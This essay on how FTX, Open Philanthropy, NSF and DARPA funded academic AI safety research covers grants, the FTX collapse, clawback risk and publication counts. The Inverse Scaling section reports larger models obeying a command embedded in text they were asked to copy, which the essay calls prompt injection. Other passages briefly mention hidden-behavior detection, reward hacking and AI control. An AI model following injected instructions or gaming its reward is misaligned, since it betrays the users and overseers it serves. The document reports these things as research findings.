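These seven grants total about $4 million, an average of $577,000, which is somewhat less than the average award in Open Philanthropy's 2021 request. Only Häggström's was a regrant. The other six almost certainly came through the open call, since the single AI grant that staff had made by June was for about $5 million. If so, roughly $3.7 million of the open call's $5 million for AI went to university researchers. The open call was therefore the main source of money for academics, although staff liked it least of their funding channels. Regranting, which they preferred, mostly paid for students, independent researchers and nonprofits.

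The fund's example of an alignment project it might not otherwise have considered was a grant for Lionel Levine, his students and his collaborators. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the fund "gave" Cornell the $1.5 million, but the article doesn't distinguish between money FTX had given and money it had only promised. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records the later grant without mentioning FTX. Levine's group ended up with 23% of what it had expected if Cornell had received nothing from FTX, but the second grant may have covered the rest if FTX had already paid most of it.

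Brown's case is just as unclear. Open Philanthropy gave Utah exactly half the amount FTX had promised, for work on the same subject. FTX may have already paid the other half, or Open Philanthropy may have wanted a smaller project.

Tom Goldstein at Maryland received $350,000 over three years to study how neural networks generalize to examples they haven't seen before. This grant, which isn't on the July lists, is the clearest rescue of a university group. Open Philanthropy explicitly linked it to its call for people affected by the collapse.

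### Contests and prizes

The fund also promised money for contests, which pay for finished work and don't require anyone to give up a research program first. The most successful was the Inverse Scaling Prize, for which the fund promised $250,000. Entrants had to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organizers included Ethan Perez, one of Open Philanthropy's 2020 fellows.

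*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organizers' paper on the results, describes 11 winning tasks. In one, a model has to complete the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models are more likely to write "fonder" because they have memorized the saying better. In another, a model sees several bets that turned out as the odds suggested, then has to judge a bad bet that happened to win. Smaller models guess, while many larger ones learn the wrong rule from the examples and consistently approve of the bet because it paid off.

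The task most relevant to security tested whether a model would copy a sentence without obeying a command inside it. Very small models couldn't copy reliably. Models trained with about 10²¹ arithmetic operations could, but models trained with more did worse again because they began to follow the command. The organizers measured performance by the probability a model gave to the right answer, so some of the decline may reflect greater confidence in wrong answers rather than more wrong answers. Attacks that place commands in text, called prompt injection, are now a practical problem for anyone who lets an AI system read untrusted text.

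*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times more computation. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On most of the others, performance fell and then recovered as models grew. The paper attributed this pattern to an easier task hidden inside the real one. A medium-sized model can do only the easier task, while a very large one can tell the two apart. The organizers replied that on three of the recovered tasks, the largest model still did worse than the smallest.

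Researchers were still studying the question in 2026. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28 percentage points. Choosing the problems that small models won guarantees a gap in their favor, and some of those wins will be luck, so the average is less striking than it sounds. Still, work on the topic has continued after the prize and spread to groups the prize didn't pay, so it does well on the test for an established line of research.

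The prize money probably did not come from FTX. The organizers thank Open Philanthropy for funding the prize, and Open Philanthropy lists $49,500 for it, about a fifth of what FTX had promised. The smaller sum may have been enough because the judges gave no grand or second prizes. They thought no entry had demonstrated a serious real-world failure convincingly enough. FTX's promise may still have helped the contest get started.

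The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks co-founded, had mixed results with the projects FTX promised to fund. The pledges were $50,000 for a contest to detect neural networks with hidden behavior, $30,000 for three prizes for papers on robustness, and up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. The center's *Field Building* lists the contest and the robustness prizes among its 2022 projects.

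The Center for AI Safety cancelled its *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, which offered between $100,000 and $500,000 in total and was to accept entries until August 2023. In a forum comment that appears to be about this contest, the organizer Oliver Z wrote that it had lost its funding "due to the FTX Collapse". Open Philanthropy opened its own call for benchmarks in November 2023, with far more money, so academics who wanted to build safety tests lost a year at most.

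Another of the center's contests was on using AI to forecast events. In *Source of funding*, a post on the contest's message board, hrosspet (2022) asked whether the prizes depended on FTX, because winning might carry a legal risk. Someone replied in January 2023 that the organizers were still waiting for Open Philanthropy's decision.

### November 2022

In early November, a CoinDesk article about the close ties between FTX and Bankman-Fried's trading firm led customers to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* quotes the staff's "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity"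 of the business behind the fund. They could no longer process grants, but in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues offered to answer grantees' questions as private individuals.

The following spring, Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000. University projects had grants worth more than $13 million in all, much of it for subjects other than AI safety, such as economic growth at Brown and antibodies at Boston University. One student told Reuters that hundreds of others probably had grants of $10,000 to $50,000, an estimate based on the size of online groups.

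The Future Fund had promised Korbinian Kettnaker $158,000 for fees and living costs during his PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, which he started that October. It had paid none of the money when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to suspend his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

### The clawback claims

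Grantees who had received their money risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can demand back payments made before the collapse and share them among the people the company owes. Reuters described a rule that covers the 90 days before the filing, which in this case meant payments since 13 August 2022. US law also lets an estate pursue some older payments if the company made them while committing fraud, so grantees paid in the spring were at risk too.

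In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue. FTX didn't mention the Future Fund by name. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen recipients who had each been given between $100,000 and $2 million. None had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

Some grantees chose to give the money back. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after his 2015 grant, had received $1.25 million. Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX* records its public promise to set the money aside and return it. Effective Ventures US, which housed several effective altruism projects, reached a settlement with the estate. A commenter in the forum thread *Habryka's Quick takes* thought Effective Ventures had probably concluded that it had no workable defense for payments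 made in 2022. If so, researchers who kept their grants were relying mainly on the estate not suing over such small amounts, rather than on a legal defense.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. Grantees should be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone doesn't preserve a claim. Foreign grantees may have to wait longer, and one commenter in New Zealand planned to allow six years, the limit under that country's law. Another commenter had kept a small grant untouched until the deadline and then donated all of it to charity.

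For most academics, the clawback threat seems to have ended without a lawsuit, after two years in which they couldn't be sure they would keep their grant money. By 2026, the FTX cases in the news were about other people. Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026) describes settlements reached in May, in a lawsuit by FTX's customers, with a law firm, an accounting firm and a former basketball player. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* reports that the customers' lawyers wanted someone other than the estate to distribute the money. Neither report mentions research grants.

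### What Open Philanthropy was willing to replace

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help. They could apply if their money had never arrived, or if they had received it but wanted to return it. The form was short, and applicants could reuse what they had sent to FTX. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the value of stability, but it would judge each project by its usual standards and expected to reject some, possibly a sizeable fraction.

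It also declined to insure grantees against clawbacks. A commenter pointed out that insurance could have made the claims more likely, since nobody bothers to sue a philosophy student who can't pay unless the student has a rich insurer.

At the same time, Open Philanthropy grants were becoming harder to get. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explained that the organization would have to raise its standard for grants aimed at the long-term future, though it didn't yet know by how much. Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments of this kind until the end of January 2023, the same week as Kettnaker's deadline. Even researchers who had never taken FTX money now faced more competition for the remaining funding.

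The replacement grants were modest. Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on helping individual grantees change their career plans, and listed its grants to organizations separately. Adding Goldstein's grant brings the total it explicitly tied to the collapse to about $1.1 million. Levine's and Brown's grants would bring it to nearly $1.6 million if they were also responses to the collapse. Some of the other university researchers had less need of replacement funding. Dragan, for example, worked with Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy had already given more than $17 million.

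### Did eight months of money change anyone's topic?

Most of the seven university researchers were continuing work they had already begun. Dragan had co-written the first papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Brown had published with her on how to verify a robot's values, and Häggström had written a book on the dangers of new technologies. The fund described Shi as a PhD student already working on AI safety. Sergey Levine, an expert on robot learning, was at least applying his methods to a new problem.

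Lionel Levine is the best candidate for a change of direction, because he was a mathematician known for work on probability. He was already interested in alignment when he applied to the fund with a project on it, but a $1.5 million grant could still have determined whether that interest became a side project or a research group with students. The later Open Philanthropy grant suggests that he continued, probably on a smaller scale.

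The collapse created an unusual chance to measure the effects of such grants. Whether FTX had paid a grantee by 10 November depended partly on paperwork and had little to do with the quality of the research. The fund had approved both the grantees who had their money and those still waiting, so comparing them would be a fairer test than comparing winners with rejected applicants. The comparison would require the payment records and have to account for replacement grants and returned money. Because so few academics work on AI safety, the result would be rough at best.

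The drawbacks of relying on a few donors are easier to see. A professor who takes on a PhD student makes a commitment of about five years, and the fund lasted less than nine months. Having a second donor usually protects against such a loss, but Open Philanthropy, the second donor here, had similar priorities and suddenly had many more applicants. One of its former employees also ran the FTX fund. A group whose project appealed to FTX but not to Open Philanthropy had no obvious alternative. Kettnaker had only one source of support, while Russell's group thanked six in its 2016 paper, including NSF and DARPA, and could have lost any one of them without having to let a student go.

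## Did private money set the academic agenda?

The grants changed what some professors and students worked on, but a few dozen people can change subject without much effect on a field. To redirect a whole field, donors have to offer enough money to make up for the years scientists have spent learning something else. An economist has estimated that the amount needed in medical research is high.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

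The best evidence comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of the NIH. The agency mostly supports projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls for applications on narrow subjects, such as pediatric brain tumors, and sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Private donors gave much the same reason for funding AI safety.

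Myers first had to measure how far each call lay from a scientist's earlier work. Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* describes an algorithm that scores the similarity of two documents, a and b, by adding up the topics they share:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j)).

Here f(j) is how common topic j is in the literature, and λ(j, x) rises with the number of times topic j appears in document x. Two documents in which the same rare virus appears repeatedly score much higher than two that share only a common word like "cell".

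Myers then looked at who applied, treating each scientist's decision as a trade-off between the money available, the likely number of competitors and the difficulty of changing direction. If scientists are as willing to apply to a call far from their current research as to a closer one that pays a quarter as much, the difference is the extra money they need to make the larger move.

By Myers's method, a scientist needs four times as much money to change research direction by one standard deviation. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and describes the change as "qualitatively small". In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against a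 monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The scientist would need about four times the expected funding to find the average project equally appealing.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%, more than any common type of NIH grant provides. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists' decisions to apply depended much less on money than on how similar the call was to their own work. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

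The 2015 competition's grants of about $60,000 a year were 6% of Myers's extra $1 million. The awards from Open Philanthropy's 2021 request averaged $690,000 over two years, so each year's funding was about a third of the $1 million. Even if the price of changing topic rose in proportion to the size of the change, $690,000 would pay for a change of about 5%. On these figures, both programs should have attracted mainly people whose work was already close to the topic, which fits the worry about relabelling and the records of several 2022 winners.

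The figures are probably too high for computer science, though. One piece of equipment in a biology laboratory can cost more than $100,000, while a machine learning group can often study a new question with the computers and students it already has. Myers also studied scientists deciding whether to compete for a pool of money, so the estimates don't correspond exactly to the size of one award. And the donors needed only a few dozen professors to change topics, so they could look for those who already wanted to rather than persuade the typical professor.

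Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the call's aims, but both effects faded after four to five years. If the same happened in AI safety, professors who won awards in April 2022 would drift back to their old subjects in 2026 and 2027. Anyone with a list of their papers could check this, after allowing for the general rush toward language models.

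Other research on funding suggests something similar. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting publications in large EU and NIH programs, and found that the funders' strategies changed the descriptions more than the publications. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered professors hypothetical grants and found that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. This suggests that a two-year award does little to encourage anyone to take risks.

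Targeted grants can still be worthwhile. Myers found that their extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) warns that teams may have less impact when they work outside their familiar area, and repeats an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to support people already working on it. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's grants to established robustness researchers were sensible, even though they led hardly anyone to change research topics.

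For students, the obstacle is often admission to a program. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants changing disciplines face an admissions penalty, and that a recommender from the new discipline cuts it by roughly three quarters. The evidence comes from one institution. If the result holds more widely, a professor who works on safety makes it easier for students from other disciplines to enter the field, a benefit that would not appear in a count of the professor's own papers.

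### How much research there is

Counts of AI safety papers vary widely because there is no agreed definition of what to include. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, wrote its own broad definition, which covers present harms such as bias. Semafor reports in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* that some people in the field have criticized the trend toward wider definitions of AI safety, while others have praised it.

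ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The field grew 312% over the later period, with an especially large jump in 2023. But AI safety articles made up only about 2% of AI research in both periods, so most of the growth in the broad field of AI safety reflects the growth of AI research in general.

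ETO's *AI safety* has the newest country figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with US authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. US output grew by 66%, compared with 119% for Britain and 365% for China. These private grants went mostly to American universities, so if they had driven the broad field, US output should have grown faster. But US output started from a high base, and it is easy to miss growth in a small area like alignment in a broad count.

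A narrower count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026 by title and abstract, separating work on misalignment and the risks of advanced AI from ordinary research on reliability, explanation and fairness. By this count, 2,328 papers were about AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers | Events |
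| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | Second class of Open Philanthropy fellows |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | Third class of fellows |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | Open Philanthropy's request for proposals, in October |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | Awards from that request in April, ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | NSF program on safe learning systems, Open Philanthropy's benchmark call |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | Most of the benchmark awards |
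| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | Open Philanthropy's $40 million technical call |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | AI Forge, a new NSF and DARPA program |

The 2026 row omits NeurIPS, so the full-year number will be higher. The classifier will have made mistakes, and safety researchers also publish a lot outside these conferences. Still, a few doubtful cases can't explain an increase from 0.3% to 8.3%.

### What the timing suggests

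The 2015 competition did not lead to a quick rise in conference papers on safety. Its longest grants ended in August 2018, and in 2019 these three conferences accepted 2,701 papers, nine of them on safety. The competition may have helped make later growth possible, but something else must have determined when that growth happened.

The academic agenda may have come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published in June 2016, nine months after those grants began. It turned broad worries into five research problems: side effects, reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way), supervision that can keep up with complex tasks, safe exploration, and changes between training and use. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) credits this agenda with popularizing AI safety in the academic literature. AI safety caught on slowly, though,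 and the conferences accepted only 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021.

*Concrete Problems* was not fully independent of philanthropy either, because the companies and the donors relied on some of the same people. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, was then at Google but also advised Open Philanthropy, and three co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, also took part in the donors' programs.

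Companies were already spending more on AI safety than universities in 2016, according to rough estimates based partly on informal conversations. The estimates put the combined safety budgets of DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain at $0.7 million in 2015, $1.6 million in 2016 and $2.1 million in 2017, and technical safety spending in universities at about $1.2 million in 2016. Companies have remained important in the research literature, with Google DeepMind staff appearing on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

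The sharpest rise came in 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled. Conferences accept papers several months after submission, so this was the first year in which nearly all of the papers had been submitted after ChatGPT came out. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models grew by 886% from 2019 to 2024. But professors with two-year awards from April 2022 would also have been publishing by 2024, so the dates alone don't separate the effect of the grants from that of ChatGPT.

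Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text, 120, or about 5%, credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments, and eight credit the Future of Life Institute. The number of safety papers rose by 269 in 2024, more than twice the number that credited Open Philanthropy in all eight years. The share of safety papers connected to a known safety organization or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026.

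These figures miss some connections and don't capture indirect influence. A student might learn the subject from an Open Philanthropy fellow, use a benchmark the funder paid for, and acknowledge only an NSF grant. MATS, a training program Open Philanthropy supported from the beginning, hosted the work behind 48 papers. But direct grants paid for only a small part of the growth, and their share fell as more researchers entered the field.

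### How a private priority entered a public call

On 27 February 2023, NSF announced a $20 million program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A forum post from the time, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, mentions a year of negotiation before the announcement. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the program. If that was the whole private contribution, the donor persuaded NSF to spend about $3 for every $1 donated.

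In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF planned about nine awards in each of two years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones, which had to include experiments on a real system, up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list their assumptions about its surroundings, and show how they would test it. NSF returned proposals that left out any required part. It did not want work that made a system safer only by making it more accurate, or research on defending systems against attackers.

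Some of the language in NSF's call was very close to Open Philanthropy's. NSF warned of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", the problem that Beckstead and Bergal had called competent misgeneralization in the 2021 request. It also wanted ways to reverse-engineer a trained model's internal logic, much as Olah had asked. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, but the partnership had already given the donors a way to influence what a federal call said.

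The first awards looked more like traditional engineering. NSF gave $10.9 million to eleven projects, an average of about $990,000. Eight dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or other machines that learn to act, and one with recognizing unfamiliar data. Only two focused on systems that generate text or other content. One, at Harvard, sought mathematical guarantees about generative AI in the near and long term.

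The difference has at least two explanations. NSF's reviewers may have preferred projects with precise guarantees, which are easier to state for a robot's movements than for a conversation. The agency also had its own interest in the subject. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) identifies the safety of autonomous systems as the program's catalyst, and *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists earlier NSF programs on secure computing and on machines that combine software with physical parts. Open Philanthropy probably helped NSF expand work it already valued, and influenced the program's wording more than its choice of winners.

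The program closed after its second deadline, in January 2024. It made further awards, and CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes one of them. The grant holders met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 for a workshop that aimed to broaden the program's scope, according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. Greg Durrett, one of the 2022 winners, led a discussion there, and Daniel Brown, whom the FTX Future Fund had promised a grant, also took part. NSF has since archived the program.

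In 2026, NSF took up several of the same subjects again in AI Forge, which it runs with DARPA. AI Forge covers interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control, which includes groundwork for keeping meaningful human control over future, more capable systems. That groundwork would have fitted easily into one of Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, but NSF names no philanthropic partner. AI companies and more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems, so the ideas may have reached the government through the companies, earlier grants or the agencies' own experience.

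### Did the money steer research away from present harms?

If donors controlled the agenda, the topics they paid for should have grown faster than the others. Interpretability fits this pattern best. Open Philanthropy supported it repeatedly, and it is the largest safety topic in the conference count, with 657 papers. But companies also invested heavily in it, and DARPA had its own program on explaining AI.

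Training methods for alignment come second, with 457 papers. Companies needed those methods to make their assistants useful, so the topic would probably have grown without donors. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, before most of the awards from the 2021 request could have led to papers. Open Philanthropy had paid for some robustness work, but so had government agencies, and the researchers had started it for their own reasons.

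Other topics received donors' money but stayed small at these conferences. Agent foundations, the kind of mathematical work that MIRI pursued, produced 27 papers in eight years. Russell's center and its partner received about $19.5 million in grants, yet assistance games were still poorly studied in 2025, although the center also worked on other subjects. AI control had only nine conference papers, but it is much newer, and government programs now request it, which suggests that conference papers are a poor measure of its influence.

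The counts give no clear sign that research on present harms shrank as private safety funding grew. ETO found notable clusters of work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias from 2017 to 2022. Public money also went to related subjects. NSF and the US standards agency NIST gave $20 million, as much as the whole safe learning program, to an institute called TRAILS. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the institute's latest projects, which include measuring how people express trust in AI and helping local governments with AI policy.

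Research on present harms grew, but it might have grown faster without the donors. A better test would compare fairness papers with other machine learning topics before and after the grants. If fairness fell behind only after 2022, the rush toward language models would be as likely a cause as philanthropy. The test would be more informative if it also checked whether safety grants led individual researchers to drop work on fairness.

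The donors' strongest reply is that their money was additional. Open Philanthropy did not take it from a budget for fairness research. If it had not funded AI safety, most of the money would probably have gone to Good Ventures' other causes, such as global health, or stayed in the foundation. Professors who had never applied to Open Philanthropy could still apply to the same NSF programs.

That argument is convincing about the donors' own money, but less so about the other resources it drew in. A PhD student who works on deception in language models can't spend the same years on discrimination in lending. NSF's share of the safe learning program came from its computing budget, which could have funded other work. The available evidence can't show whether that work would have included research on present harms or just more robotics.

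Pressure on scientists' existing funding can also make them change topics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had more trouble getting grants as tensions rose, and tended to change topics. Those who stayed closest to their old work lost more funding. Private safety grants could not apply this pressure, because ignoring them did not reduce a professor's existing funding.

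### Who pays in 2026

Academics now have several large sources of money for AI safety research.

| Funder | Program | Size | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical call from 2025 | About $40 million | 21 areas, including interpretability and attacks on AI systems |
| NSF and DARPA | AI Forge | $40 million | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness |
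| Schmidt Sciences | Science of Trustworthy AI | Perhaps $20 million in 2026 | Misalignment, measurement and oversight |
| UK AI Security Institute | Alignment Project | 60 projects in the first round | Alignment |

The figure for AI Forge comes from a government statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes a separate DARPA program for AI that combines machine learning with logical proofs. That program continues an interest in verification that predates the 2015 competition.

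Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, is the closest private alternative to Coefficient Giving for professors. Its 2026 call, summarized in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, covers research on why models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar conditions, and on methods for overseeing systems whose work people can't judge directly. If Coefficient Giving rejects a professor's alignment proposal, the professor can now take it to another donor, which was much harder in 2021.

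Across AI safety as a whole, the share of philanthropic funding that comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving, appears to be falling. It provided about 70% of the main philanthropic total in 2025, and rough projections for 2026 put its giving at $1 billion out of about $1.8 billion, or 56%. Those totals include policy work and nonprofits as well as universities, and some count the same money twice. But Coefficient Giving's budget would more than double, so its choices could affect more researchers even as its share fell.

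Some of the newer money creates a different kind of dependence. The OpenAI Foundation, which expected to give about $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models many safety researchers test. AI Forge plans to give university teams access to frontier companies' models and computers, which few professors could afford. It will also revisit its list of research problems every six months, much more often than a PhD student can change topics.
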